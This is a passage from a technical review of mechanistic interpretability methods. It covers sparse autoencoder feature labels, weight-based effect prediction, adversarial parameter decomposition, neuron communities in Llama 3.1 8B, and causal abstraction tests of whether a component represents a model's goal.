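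The comparison between the two kinds is less reliable because Hoang and colleagues selected value-like features by their effects and pointer-like features by their activity, which may explain some of the difference in shape. Most features also have no defined shape, so the results are better evidence against a single direction than for any particular alternative.

### Why a copying feature has no output direction

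A useful feature can have no effect on average. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 100 equally common words, and one of its features helps it copy a word from earlier in the prompt. Removing the feature lowers that word's logit by 1 and leaves the other logits unchanged.

Removing the copying feature lowers only the logit of the word the prompt calls for, such as "apple" or "car", so its effects on prompts for different words are at right angles. Averaged over all 100 words, removal lowers every logit by 0.01, and lowering them all equally leaves the probabilities unchanged. Grouping features by their average effect on the output would therefore put the copying feature with features that do nothing, even if the model can't copy without it.

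One can avoid this by keeping the effects in different contexts separate, so that two copying features would have matching lists of effects and end up in the same group. Another option is to record the logit of the correct word for each prompt, which falls by 1 every time. But on prompts where "Paris" is correct, a feature that always promotes "Paris" would look the same as a copying feature. Changing the word to be copied separates the two, because the copying feature then promotes the new word while the other feature still promotes "Paris".

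Hoang and colleagues point out that the results for pointer-like features fit this explanation. But a feature with erratic effects would also produce a diffuse cloud. Ruling that out would require showing that each feature's effect follows the word the prompt supplies. The effects might also be simpler near the SAE's layer, before later layers spread them over the vocabulary.

### Predicting effects from the weights

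Liu and Deng tried to work out what a feature does without running the model on any text. They multiplied its two vectors by the weights that connect them to the rest of the model:

- The encoder vector times the token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input, gives the tokens that should switch the feature on.
- The decoder vector times the output weights gives the tokens that the feature should promote, as in the logit lens.
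- The decoder vector times the query and key weights of the next layer's attention heads gives the feature's part in attention. Queries determine what a position in the text looks for, and keys determine which positions attract attention.

They called a feature's output semantic if its top ten tokens had similar spellings and embeddings and its scores were concentrated on a few tokens. In Gemma 2 9B, 26% of features met this standard. The share ranged from 10% to 50% with looser or stricter cutoffs, but the pattern across layers was stable.

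In Llama 3.1 8B, almost no features in the early layers had a semantic output, compared with over half in the last layer. Semantic inputs were common in the early layers but negligible after the first third of the model. In the Gemma models, semantic inputs and outputs were both common in the early and late layers and rarer in the middle.

Gemma uses the same token vectors at its input and output, while Llama uses separate ones. Gemma's shared vectors probably explain why the logit lens gives "primary" for the layer-8 feature although amplifying the feature produces "school". In Gemma, a decoder vector that marks the current word as "primary" for later layers will also point towards the output vector for "primary", so the logit lens will list that token as a prediction. A clear list of output tokens for a feature in an early layer of Gemma may therefore show what the feature detects.

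To test the predictions, Liu and Deng took features that met the criteria and set them to zero on the text that activated them most. For comparison, they set to zero another feature that did not meet the criteria but was active at the same place and had a decoder vector of similar length. They tested up to 100 pairs per layer in several layers of Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

| Prediction from the weights | Effect measured | Pairs in which the predicted feature had the larger effect |
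|---|---|---|
| Promotes a particular token | Change in that token's logit | 88–100% |
| Makes a position attend to a few features | Change in where that position attends | 93–100% |
| Makes a position attract attention | Change in attention from later positions | 88–98% |

For the first prediction, the median logit change was between 0.8 and 7.1, depending on the layer, compared with at most 0.13 for the other features. Choosing the token that the first feature was supposed to promote favours that feature, but this can't explain why the predictions for the whole vocabulary also changed much more.

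A more serious limitation is that the experiments matched the lengths of the decoder vectors but not the activations that multiply them. Each tested feature was at its strongest activation, while its partner only had to be active, so some of the gap may reflect stronger activation. The experiments still support using the weights to find features worth testing, but they are weaker evidence for how much larger a semantic feature's effect is than that of an equally active feature.

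The attention results suggest one reason both scores from Arad and colleagues were low in the middle layers. In the Gemma models, the features' potential to take part in attention was highest in those layers, and a feature that changes which tokens the model attends to need not resemble any token itself. Neither a label based on activating texts nor a list of promoted tokens would describe this function.

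Ablation can't test the first of Liu and Deng's projections, because setting a feature to zero removes its output to later layers but doesn't show what activates it. Testing that requires changing the input text. In the test that *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes, a language model uses the feature's label to write some examples that should activate the feature and some that should not. The label passes if the first set produces higher activation on average.

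### Three descriptions of one feature

A correct detection label for the layer-8 feature would be "the word 'primary'", and one could monitor the feature to tell when the model is processing that word. But the label gives no reason to expect that amplifying the feature will make the model write "primary", or that removing it will stop the model from writing it.

The weights show what the feature can act on directly, including attention heads that would not appear in any label. They don't show how often the model uses a connection, and some connections may be interference weights. They also leave out effects that pass through several later layers, such as the one that turns "primary" into "school".

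Only an intervention shows what a feature changes, and the result applies to the contexts and kind of intervention tested. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, removed features tied to single words at every depth of several models. Removal significantly lowered the word's logit in 178 of 208 combinations of layer, model and sparse autoencoder. This happened in early layers too, where Arad and colleagues found that amplifying features on a neutral prompt had almost no effect. The two results are compatible because most changes were small. For ordinary nouns, the logit fell by 0.06 on average and changed by more than 0.1 for only 13% of features.

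The result also depends on the SAE. With one family of SAEs, the affected word recovered to within twice its original rank 96–98% of the time, while features from two other families were harder to replace. Cho and colleagues suspect the training procedure is responsible, since changing only the SAE's activation function did not explain the difference. A small effect may therefore mean this SAE's feature is easy to replace, even if the model relies heavily on the word it represents.

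One practical response is to give each feature more than one label. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) found that combining descriptions of a feature's activating texts with descriptions of its output gave the best results on tests of both. *From Input to Output* (2026) adds a third description, of how the two are connected. In its example, a feature responds to text about cats, and amplifying it makes the model more affectionate. The label "cats" would work well for monitoring this feature, but it could mislead someone who amplified the feature to make the model talk about cats.

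## Methods that combine weights, activity and ablation

Parameter decomposition splits a network's weights, rather than its units, into parts. It treats all the weights as one long vector and writes it as a sum of vectors of the same length, called parameter components. Each component should do one job, and only a few should matter for any one input. A neuron's incoming weights can go to one component and its outgoing weights to another, so the neuron doesn't have to be grouped either with the units that are active alongside it or with those that have the same effect.

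### From attributions to random ablations

The first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition (2025), trained components to be simple, to add up to the network's weights, and to be needed as rarely as possible. For each input, it used gradients to estimate how much each component contributed to the output, kept the k largest contributors, and ran the network again with only those. Training adjusted the components until the second run reproduced the original output.

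Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, list the problems with this. Every component took as much memory as the whole network, researchers had to guess k in advance, and gradients are often a poor guide to importance. Their replacement splits each weight matrix W into subcomponents:

W ≈ Σ u_c v_cᵗ

Each subcomponent is a rank-one matrix with one input direction, v_c, and one output direction, u_c. It takes the dot product of the incoming activations with v_c and outputs u_c scaled by the result. A weight matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, so the method can separate mechanisms that share dimensions through superposition.

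The causal importance of a subcomponent on one input, g_c, is a number between 0 and 1. It is 0 if one can remove the subcomponent, wholly or partly, without changing the output, and 1 if one can't. Measuring this directly would take far too many runs, so small additional networks learn to predict it. Training then multiplies each subcomponent by a mask

m_c = g_c + (1 − g_c) r_c

where r_c is a random number between 0 and 1. An important subcomponent always stays at full strength, while an unimportant one can end up anywhere between absent and full strength. A penalty applies whenever the output changes, and another applies to high values of g_c, since otherwise the prediction networks could call everything important.

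Removing all the unimportant subcomponents at once would be a weaker test than masking them at random. Suppose a decomposition writes a weight of 2 as 2 + 5 − 5. Removing the last two terms together changes nothing, which suggests that neither matters, but removing only the −5 turns the weight into 7. Random masks rarely preserve such a cancellation, so they expose it.

The stochastic method recovered the known mechanisms of several toy networks. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) extended it to a two-layer transformer that repeats the token that followed an earlier marker. The extended method recovered the expected two steps, in which the first attention layer records which token followed the marker and the second retrieves it.

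### Ablations chosen to do damage

Random masks can miss rare combinations that break the model. In language models decomposed using only random masks, some ablations of "unimportant" subcomponents made the output worse than random. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) therefore added an optimiser that adjusts the r_c to do as much damage as possible, and called the resulting method adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD.

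They measure damage with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ p log(p/q), where p is the original model's probability for each possible next token and q is the altered model's. The divergence is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are the same. VPD's training loss has five terms.

| Term | What it penalises | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | KL divergence under the most harmful masks found | "Unimportant" subcomponents that change the output in some combination |
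| Stochastic reconstruction | KL divergence under random masks | Training that stalls early or neglects ordinary ablations |
| Importance minimality | The sum of g_c^p over subcomponents and tokens | Calling everything important |
| Frequency minimality | Subcomponents that are important on many tokens | Unrelated mechanisms sharing a subcomponent |
| Remainder penalty | The squared difference between the weights and the sum of the subcomponents | Computation hidden in the remainder |

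The exponent p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training, which makes the minimality penalty behave more and more like a count of the important subcomponents. The remainder always has importance 0, so the masks can remove it too.

The frequency penalty is proportional to s_c log₂(1 + s_c), where s_c is the sum of g_c^p over the tokens in a batch. For a subcomponent that is fully important on 1,000 tokens, this expression is about 9,967. If the subcomponent combines two mechanisms that are each needed on 500 of those tokens, splitting it lowers the total to about 8,969. The ordinary importance penalty is the same either way, so it doesn't favor splitting.

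The reconstruction terms also rule out decompositions that act as lookup tables. Such a decomposition has a separate component for each training example, which reproduces the right output by itself and is labeled unimportant on every other example. Keeping only the important component would give perfect results, even though the components would have nothing to do with how the network works. Switching on a few of the others would ruin the output, and the reconstruction terms penalize that error.

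A test with a completely free adversary would be too strict, however. In a network with superposition, the mechanisms that an input doesn't need still add a little interference, most of which cancels out. The adversary could keep all the positive interference and remove all the negative. To discourage this, Bushnaq and colleagues carry the adversary's masks over from one training batch to the next, and they evaluate a decomposition using the same masks for every passage in a batch. They don't know how strict the test should be, so whether an interference weight counts as part of a mechanism depends partly on how hard the adversary searches.

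### What the objective does to the four-unit network

The original four-unit network, in which y1 = h1 + h3 and y2 = h2 + h4, has a decomposition that satisfies all these demands. Its incoming weights are the sum of two subcomponents:

- One adds (x1 + x2)/2 to every unit.
- One adds (x1 − x2)/2 to h1 and h2 and subtracts it from h3 and h4.

Its outgoing weights are also the sum of two:

- One adds half the total of the four units to both outputs.
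- One adds (h1 − h2 + h3 − h4)/2 to y1 and subtracts it from y2.

On the input (1, 2), the first incoming subcomponent sets every unit to 1.5, and the second changes the units to 1, 1, 2 and 2. The units sum to 6 either way, so both outputs remain 3. The second outgoing subcomponent always contributes 0, because h1 equals h2 and h3 equals h4. One can therefore remove all or part of either second subcomponent on every input. Only one subcomponent per matrix is important, and it treats all four units alike.

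The best solution by VPD's standard has one mechanism, which computes x1 + x2. It contains neither the co-activation grouping nor the effect grouping. This is a correct and very short account of how the network produces its outputs on this dataset, but it doesn't show which units feed which output. The weights still contain that information, with half of it in a subcomponent that has an importance of 0. The disagreement disappears because the two outputs are always equal and the objective measures only changes in the output.

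VPD mostly avoids the rescaling problem because its reconstruction terms measure changes in the output. Only the remainder penalty depends on the scale, and it matters little once the remainder is close to zero.

### Results on a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They split its 24 attention and feed-forward matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 were in use at the end. On average, 205 were important at each token. The table shows how well the model predicted text with different subcomponents switched on, and how much of the original training would have reached the same loss.

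| What is switched on | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important subcomponents, with the others at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Important subcomponents only | 2.94 | 12% |

The last figure is close to the 10% for GPT-4 with SAE features in a single layer, although here the replacement covers every layer. The comparison is rough because the two models may have been trained with different compute efficiency.

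The decomposition did less well when the masks were chosen adversarially. The KL divergence was 0.83 when the optimiser took 20 steps to find harmful masks, 3.8 at 80 steps and 40.2 at 320. Ablating some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents can therefore destroy the model's output, so the label "unimportant" doesn't guarantee that a particular ablation is harmless.

The choice of masks can also make a circuit look simpler than it is. After "< u , v", the model gives the closing bracket ">" a probability of 0.547. Bushnaq and colleagues first used the causal importances themselves as masks and found a circuit of only 14 subcomponents that predicted the bracket, but it failed completely under adversarial masks. A search with adversarial masks found a much larger circuit. They then removed the subcomponents that write the output of the second attention layer at the last token.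 This lowered the bracket's probability to 0.015 in the original model and to 0.021 in the larger circuit under adversarial masks. With ordinary masks, the same circuit still predicted the bracket with a probability of almost 1, as if the layer had no effect on the prediction.

Subcomponents also remove one disagreement caused by choosing the wrong units. Researchers usually divide attention layers into heads, but every query and key subcomponent examined in the second layer had weights in several heads. One pair makes tokens attend to the tokens just before them. Removing the pair's contribution eliminated this attention in every head where it had been moderate or strong, so grouping whole heads would have split one mechanism among several modules.

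### The comparison with transcoders

To compare VPD with transcoders, Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four feed-forward blocks at once. For a given number of active parts, VPD raised the loss less than the transcoders did, under all three ways of counting parts. But they had trained VPD to match the model's final output and the transcoders to match activations inside it. When they trained the transcoders on the final output as well, VPD's advantage disappeared.

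The matched comparison still shows a difference. Each replaced block can receive either the original model's activations or activations that already contain errors from earlier replacements. The table shows how much the loss rose when the blocks received the same kind of activations as in training, and when they received the other kind.

| Method | Same as in training | Other kind |
|---|---|---|
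| Per-layer transcoders trained on original activations | 0.18 at best | 2.9–3.5 |
| Per-layer transcoders trained on activations with errors | 0.32 at best | 1.6–2.2 |
| VPD | 0.32–0.42 | 0.32–0.42 |

The transcoders had evidently learned to work around a particular pattern of errors, so their good scores did not mean they described each block correctly. VPD's random and adversarial masks covered many kinds of partial replacement, so its training had no such separate conditions.

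VPD also seems less prone to splitting one mechanism into many narrow ones. As the number of available subcomponents increased eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, whereas the number of active transcoder features grew almost in proportion to dictionary size.

The subcomponents themselves are less stable. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition from different random starts and matched each subcomponent to the most similar one in another run. The average cosine similarity was about 0.5 for both input and output directions, but only 0.28 for whole subcomponents. Per-layer transcoders trained in the usual way scored 0.81, although those trained on the final output scored 0.44. One harmless cause is that when two subcomponents always work together, any other pair with the same sum does equally well. Bushnaq and colleagues also suspect that a network may have many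 equally faithful decompositions. In either case, a claim about one subcomponent applies only to the run it came from until someone finds that subcomponent in another run.

### Editing a subcomponent by hand

Because a subcomponent has separate input and output directions, researchers can change its output without changing which inputs activate it. In the third layer, Bushnaq and colleagues found a subcomponent that was active on the first character of emoticons such as ":)" but hardly active on colons elsewhere. They replaced its output direction with one that promotes the letter "o", so that the model would complete emoticons as surprised faces.

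The edit worked, but so did LoRA, a standard method that trains a small addition to a weight matrix. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained LoRA on 10 examples, it had fewer side effects than the hand edit on the text around emoticons but more on other text. With 947 examples, it had fewer on both. They chose emoticons because the model seemed to have a few subcomponents for that purpose alone. The experiment is good evidence that this subcomponent influences emoticons, but it provides little evidence of how often such a clean edit is possible.

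### How subcomponents become components

A subcomponent belongs to a single weight matrix, but a mechanism may use several. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore cluster the subcomponents afterwards. They count a subcomponent as in use on a token if its causal importance is above 0.01, and a group as in use if any of its members is. The clustering looks for groups that minimise

Σ s_i (log₂ k + α r_i)

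where k is the number of groups, s_i is the number of tokens on which group i is in use, and r_i is the number of subcomponents in it. The first part is the cost of naming the groups used on each token, and the second is the cost of describing their contents. The parameter α sets the balance between them.

The procedure starts with every subcomponent in its own group and repeatedly merges pairs, usually one of the few pairs with the lowest cost. It continues until only one group is left, then goes back to the point where further merging began to raise the cost. For two subcomponents that are in use equally often and share a fraction q of their tokens, merging lowers the cost if

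α < q/(1 − q) · (log₂ k)/2

With 10,000 groups and α = 6.6, two subcomponents merge if they share at least about half their tokens.

This last step clusters subcomponents by co-activation, but applies it to causal importance instead of activity. This is an improvement because subcomponents that are active but don't affect the output no longer count. But the clustering ignores what the effect is. Two subcomponents that are always needed on the same tokens are grouped together even if removing one damages y1 and removing the other damages y2. The common-cause problem therefore returns at the level of components, after the ablations.

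The clustering can also separate parts of one mechanism, because it compares subcomponents only on the same token. For example, in an attention layer, a query subcomponent active at the end of a sentence may work with a key subcomponent active at the beginning. Bushnaq and colleagues did not tune α carefully, and they mostly interpreted subcomponents one at a time. Clustering hardly improved the agreement between runs, raising the average best match from 0.28 to 0.32.

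### Decomposing a model for selected inputs

Fully decomposing a large model takes too much compute, so some researchers decompose only what the model uses on a few inputs. Christensen and Smith did this for GPT-2 Small with two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant playing basketball and one about Tiger Woods playing golf. Suppressing the directions they found for one athlete made the model much less likely to name that athlete's sport and had little effect on the other sentence.

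Two sentences produce activations in only a few directions, so the subcomponents can have arbitrary weights in all other directions. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, show that ablating such subcomponents can badly disturb unrelated text. They address this by training on ordinary text at the same time. A catch-all component handles whatever the selected inputs don't need. It stays on for ordinary text, but the adversary can remove it on the selected inputs.

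They applied this to a 12-layer model that completes "import numpy as" with "np" and "import pandas as" with "pd". Ablating the subcomponents specific to one completion removed that completion and changed almost nothing else. They also swapped the output directions of two pairs of subcomponents, and the model then completed numpy with "pd" and pandas with "np". This is stronger evidence than another successful ablation that the subcomponents connect these names to their abbreviations, because training had not optimised for swaps.

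Vigouroux and Sharkey extracted the parts that a four-layer model uses to predict CSS, the language that describes how web pages look. Bushnaq and colleagues had already decomposed the whole model, and the extraction took about 7% as much computation. The 1,638 extracted subcomponents predicted CSS fairly well on their own but did badly on every other language tested.

However, the boundaries of the parts, and how fine the parts are, depend on the selected inputs. For the two import statements, the targeted decomposition of the four-layer model had 77 subcomponents, while the full decomposition used 1,708 on the same text. Two mechanisms that always work together on the selected inputs can merge into one, even if they act separately on other inputs.

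Redundancy is a more serious problem, because minimality favours leaving out any mechanism that another can replace. Vigouroux and Sharkey trained a toy transformer so that either of two attention layers could copy a number without the other. Their decomposition missed many of the subcomponents involved, and a similar check suggests that the CSS decomposition missed some too. Deleting every subcomponent found for a dangerous fact might therefore leave a copy of the fact in the catch-all component, and full decomposition has the same weakness.

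### Tying weights to features

*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) removes the ablation requirement. Each rank-one weight component is paired with a feature of an SAE-like network and is switched on whenever that feature is active. The features are trained to reconstruct the model's activations, and the weight components are trained to reconstruct the output of the chosen weight matrix.

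This makes the method practical in larger models. Cao and colleagues decomposed one matrix each in GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-8B, then asked a language model to find the text that didn't belong among five, where the other four activated the same component. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. The language model succeeded with 57% of the new method's components and 22% of VPD's in Qwen, and with 62% and 20% in Gemma. When they removed the new method's components to change a chosen feature in Qwen, the effect was 6.7 times as concentrated on that feature as when they removed random components. Removing VPD's components did no better than removing random ones.

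These results raise serious concerns about scaling VPD, but Cao and colleagues trained the VPD versions themselves, and VPD needs careful tuning. Their editing test also measured features at the output of the edited matrix, not at the model's final output, so a component could score well by writing a strong signal that no later layer uses. The method uses a feature's activity to determine when a weight component is in use, so activity and weights agree by design, but it doesn't ensure that either agrees with effects on the output.

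### Communities of neurons

One can also combine activity and effects while keeping the network's own neurons as the units. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) searched for groups of feed-forward neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. They ran the model on ten million prompts and, at the last token of each, scored every neuron by the size of its attribution (activation times gradient) to the log-probability of the top prediction.

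For each prompt, they listed the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer. They linked two neurons if both appeared on the same prompts' lists much more often than expected by chance, given how often each appeared. For example, two unrelated neurons that each appear on 1% of the lists would both be listed for about 1,000 of the ten million prompts.

The Leiden algorithm then divided this graph into communities of strongly linked neurons. A setting called the resolution controls the size of the communities, and Shilov and colleagues pooled those from six resolutions. They kept communities with at most 128 neurons and set aside 17 "always on" neurons that appeared on more than 20% of the lists.

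Like the clustering in VPD, this groups parts that matter at the same time, whether or not they have the same effect. The score also ignores signs, so a neuron that promotes a word and one that suppresses it can end up in the same community. Shilov and colleagues therefore tested each community as a whole on new prompts, in some or all of the layers it spans:

- Necessity: setting the community's neurons to zero must change the prediction by a KL divergence of at least 0.7.
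- Sufficiency: setting all the other feed-forward neurons in those layers to zero, except the always-on ones, must change it by at most 0.2.
- Layer necessity: setting the community and the other neurons to zero together, again sparing the always-on ones, must change it by at least 0.7.

Without the last test, any group would pass as sufficient in layers that the prediction doesn't need.

### The six neurons for "an"

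One community makes the model choose words that begin with a vowel after "an". Removing it changes the model's top prediction after "Diagnostic services play an" from "essential" to "crucial". The community has six neurons, each in a different layer between layers 2 and 14. Shilov and colleagues tested it on 8,000 prompts that ended in "an", whether or not the prompts had already passed the three tests.

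| Intervention in the six layers | Median KL divergence |
|---|---|
| Remove the six neurons | 4.99 |
| Remove all neurons except four always-on ones | 3.15 |
| Keep only the six neurons and the four always-on ones | 0.053 |

Removing all but ten of the 86,016 feed-forward neurons in the six layers had almost no effect. Removing six random neurons also had almost no effect. Removing only the six neurons in the community did more damage than removing nearly all the neurons, which suggests that the remaining neurons push towards words that don't fit "an" when the six are missing.

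To see how the task is divided among the neurons, Shilov and colleagues tried all 64 on/off combinations on 100 prompts where the community had passed the tests. They kept the other neurons in the six layers off, except for the always-on ones.

| Community neurons kept | Mean KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06–0.07 |
| Those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| Those in layers 5 and 12 | About 0.2 |
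| All except those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| Only the one in layer 14 | 0.68 |
| All except those in layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| None | 4.56 |

On its own, the neuron in layer 14 produces most of the effect, yet removing it from the full community changes almost nothing. Ablating neurons one at a time would have missed all six, as with other redundant units, but the clustering had already provided a candidate group to ablate together.

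These results also show why passing the tests doesn't justify including every member of a community. Two neurons are nearly enough for this task, so the group is necessary but no single member is. But in another community, which copies names from earlier in the prompt, removing a single neuron raised the KL divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

### How much the communities explain

At least one community passed all three tests in at least one layer on 10.3% of new prompts. A single community passed in four or more layers at once on 8.7% of prompts, and in twelve or more on 3.3%. When communities were limited to 16 neurons, at least one still passed in at least one layer on 6.7% of prompts.

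A community that passes accounts for what the feed-forward neurons in those layers contribute at the last token, but not for the whole prediction, because attention, the other layers and all earlier tokens remain intact. In a sum such as "2+5=", for example, neurons at earlier tokens may have processed the numbers, and this method can't find them. At each resolution, the method also assigns a neuron to only one community, even if several mechanisms use it.

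Most communities do fairly simple things. A language model sorted 5,281 of them by function and assigned 42% to common phrases, such as completing "each other", and 20% to suppressing a particular word. Only 4% involved retrieval or computation. Grammar accounted for 3% of the communities but 15% of the prompts that any community explained, because rules such as when to use "an" apply often. Some labels may be wrong, and this method finds common behaviours most easily.

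Some of the coverage could come from influential neurons that happen to be grouped together. To check this, Shilov and colleagues shuffled neurons between communities within each layer in a smaller run with one million prompts. They also replaced the score that selects neurons for the lists, while keeping the clustering method and the three tests the same.

| How the neurons were scored | Prompts covered |
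|---|---|
| Activation times gradient | 9.9% |
| Gradient only | 6.3% |
| Activation only, in three versions | 2.5–2.7% |
| Shuffled communities | 2.9% |

Communities built from the most active neurons did no better than shuffled ones. The tests measure effects on the output, which favours scores that include the gradient. But a group of neurons must pass tests like these to support a claim that it produces a behaviour, and in this model co-activity alone was a poor way to find such groups.

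## What would show that a component implements a model's goal

A system with a goal brings about some outcome by different means in different circumstances. This involves more than producing a behaviour, as the six neurons that make Llama choose a suitable word after "an" do. "This component implements the model's goal" can mean any of four things, and people often treat evidence for a weak claim as evidence for a strong one.

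| Claim about the component | Evidence needed | Grouping that can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| It carries information about the goal | Its activity predicts the goal on new inputs | Co-activation |
| Altering it changes behaviour | Ablating or patching it has a larger effect than doing the same to similar components | Effect |
| The network uses it as a representation of the goal | Copying in its value from a run with another goal redirects behaviour towards that goal, while copying from a run with the same goal changes little | Effect, together with a record of what activates the component |
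| It selects actions for the goal across situations | The same copying works in new situations, including ones where the goal and its usual correlates separate | None alone, though weights can show how the component reaches the actions |

An invented agent shows how one of these claims can be true while another is false. The agent stands on a track and walks to a lamp on its left or right. Unit P is 5 when the lamp is on the left and 6 when it is on the right, and the agent walks whenever P is above 1. Unit Q is −1 when the lamp is on the left and 1 when it is on the right, and its sign determines which way the agent walks.

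One can tell where the lamp is from P, and setting P to zero stops the agent, so P carries information about the goal and affects behaviour. But changing P from 5 to 6 in a run where the lamp is on the left has no effect on what the agent does. Copying in a new value of Q turns the agent round, so the network uses Q to represent where to go.

Even Q might track brightness rather than the lamp. If the lamp has always been the brightest thing near the track, recording, ablation and copying would give the same results in either case. Telling the two apart requires switching the lamp off and opening a bright window on the other side.

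### Three accounts of representation

On the simplest account, a component represents whatever can be reliably read from its activity, so recordings are enough to identify what it represents. In support of this account, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, note that if a simple linear readout can extract some information, later parts of the system can probably use it too. But those parts may not actually use it. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite a study of human vision in which an object's category could be decoded from much of the visual system, but only some of those areas predicted how people categorised the object. The dispensable motion axis in the recurrent networks of Saha and colleagues is an example in artificial networks.

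On a second account, which many philosophers hold in some form, what a component represents depends on its causal role, meaning what activates it and what it does in turn. Geiger and colleagues adopt three conditions for a component to represent a property in a task. The component must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to do the task, and the component must be able to misrepresent the property.

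Misrepresentation is the hardest problem. Suppose Q is occasionally positive when the lamp is on the left, and the agent then walks the wrong way. We would like to say that Q misrepresents the lamp's position, but we could also say that it correctly represents "lamp on the right, or one of these odd cases", which fits the agent's behaviour perfectly. Geiger and colleagues suggest two reasons to prefer the simpler description: it may predict new behaviour better, and the larger system may treat the odd cases as errors and tend to correct them. So our choice of description partly determines whether the agent has a goal it sometimes fails to reach or a stranger goal it always reaches.

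A third account requires a mechanism, a set of parts whose roles and dependencies together explain the behaviour. Hu and colleagues distinguish between showing that a part matters, showing what it does, and showing how the parts are organised. In zebra finches, for example, temporarily silencing one brain region immediately disrupts singing, but birds recover from permanent damage to the same region. The immediate effect evidently came partly from disrupting other circuits, so it did not reliably show what the region itself does.

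An experiment on mice that had to remember a planned movement during a delay gives an example for organisation. Neural activity in both hemispheres predicted the movement. When experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity quickly returned to the pattern for the planned movement. When they silenced both, the pattern did not return before the delay ended. Each hemisphere could hold the plan and restore it in the other, which neither recordings nor silencing one side would have shown.

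He and his colleagues make a related point using the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of analysis. For a cash register, the levels are what it computes (addition), the algorithm (carrying digits from one column to the next) and the implementation (gears or chips). The claim "This component implements the model's goal" connects the first level with the third but leaves out the algorithm.

### Comparing a network with an algorithm

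Causal abstraction is a way to test whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) sets out the mathematics. The main tool is the interchange intervention, which on a network is activation patching. The new step is to make the matching change in the algorithm and check whether the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

In symbols, let L be the network and H the algorithm. Let τ translate the network's activations into values of the algorithm's variables, and let ω translate an intervention i on the network into one on the algorithm. The algorithm abstracts the network if

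τ(Run(L after i)) = Run(H after ω(i))

for every intervention that ω covers. Intervening on the network and then translating must give the same result as translating the intervention and running the algorithm. In practice, researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of tested interventions for which the two answers agree.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a task from psychology. A subject sees two pairs of objects and must say whether the pairs show the same relation, so the answer is yes if both pairs match or neither does. The obvious algorithm compares the objects in each pair, then compares the two results. A slightly adapted version of their network has four units in its first hidden layer:

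- p1 = max(0, x1 − x2) and p2 = max(0, x2 − x1)
- q1 = max(0, x3 − x4) and q2 = max(0, x4 − x3)

Each x is 0 or 1. With a = p1 + p2 and b = q1 + q2, later layers compute y = max(0, |a − b| − 0.99(a + b)), and y = 0 means yes. On the input (1, 0, 1, 0), the two values in each pair differ, a and b are both 1, and y is 0.

If we copy p1 and p2 from a run on (1, 1, 1, 0), where the first pair matches, both units become 0, y becomes 0.01 and the answer changes to no. The algorithm gives the same answer if we change its first comparison to "match". But copying p1 alone can fail. The first pair also differs in (0, 1, 1, 0), so copying from a run on that input should change nothing. Yet p1 is 0 in that run, and copying only p1 makes both units 0, as if the pair matched. So p1 and p2 together represent the variable "first pair matches".

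The units p1 and p2 are never active on the same input, so a grouping based on joint firing would separate them. Their outgoing weights are identical, so a grouping based on output gradients puts them together. In this network, only the gradient-based grouping finds the part that represents the relation.

Trained networks rarely match an algorithm this neatly. Geiger and colleagues report that in a network trained on this task, no sets of neurons matched the algorithm's variables, but they found sets of directions that did by rotating the axes of a layer. Rotating the axes also revealed subspace-level modules in recurrent networks.

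### A test that any network can pass

A rotation is a mild recoding, and stronger recodings cause problems. For example, a system could have two internal variables, D1 and D2. D1 records whether the first pair matches, but nothing uses it. D2 computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and the output copies it. Nothing in this system compares the second pair separately, but one can define "the second pair matches" as "D1 equals D2", which is correct on every ordinary run.

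Setting the first comparison to "match" then requires fixing D1 at 1 and rewriting the rule for D2 so that it compares only the second pair. If such rewriting is allowed, the system passes every test for the two-step algorithm, because the intervention adds the step that the system lacks.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a general version of this. If researchers may recode each layer in any reversible way, then under fairly weak conditions any algorithm for a task abstracts any network that solves that task. The possible inputs must be countable, as texts are. Every layer must preserve all information about the input and have, for each possible output, some activation that leads to it. The network must also be large enough for the algorithm to fit. A sufficiently flexible recoding can then, in effect, identify the input, work out the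 algorithm's answer and pick an activation that produces it, so the recoding rather than the network carries out the algorithm.

Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised a similar worry decades earlier, arguing that, on a loose enough definition, almost any physical system implements any computation. Later definitions required the system's causal structure to match the algorithm's, which seemed to solve the problem. The theorem shows that even this requirement rules nothing out if one may choose the system's parts freely.

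The experiments went further than the theorem by including networks that could not do the task. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia language models on the Mary-and-John task, using an algorithm whose one internal variable records the order of the names. With a flexible recoding, untrained models of every size reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy. The 410-million-parameter model began to solve the task around training step 3,000, but with an eight-layer recoding it matched the algorithm almost perfectly at every step, including before training. If a search can find an algorithm for choosing names in random weights, a similar search could find a goal there too.

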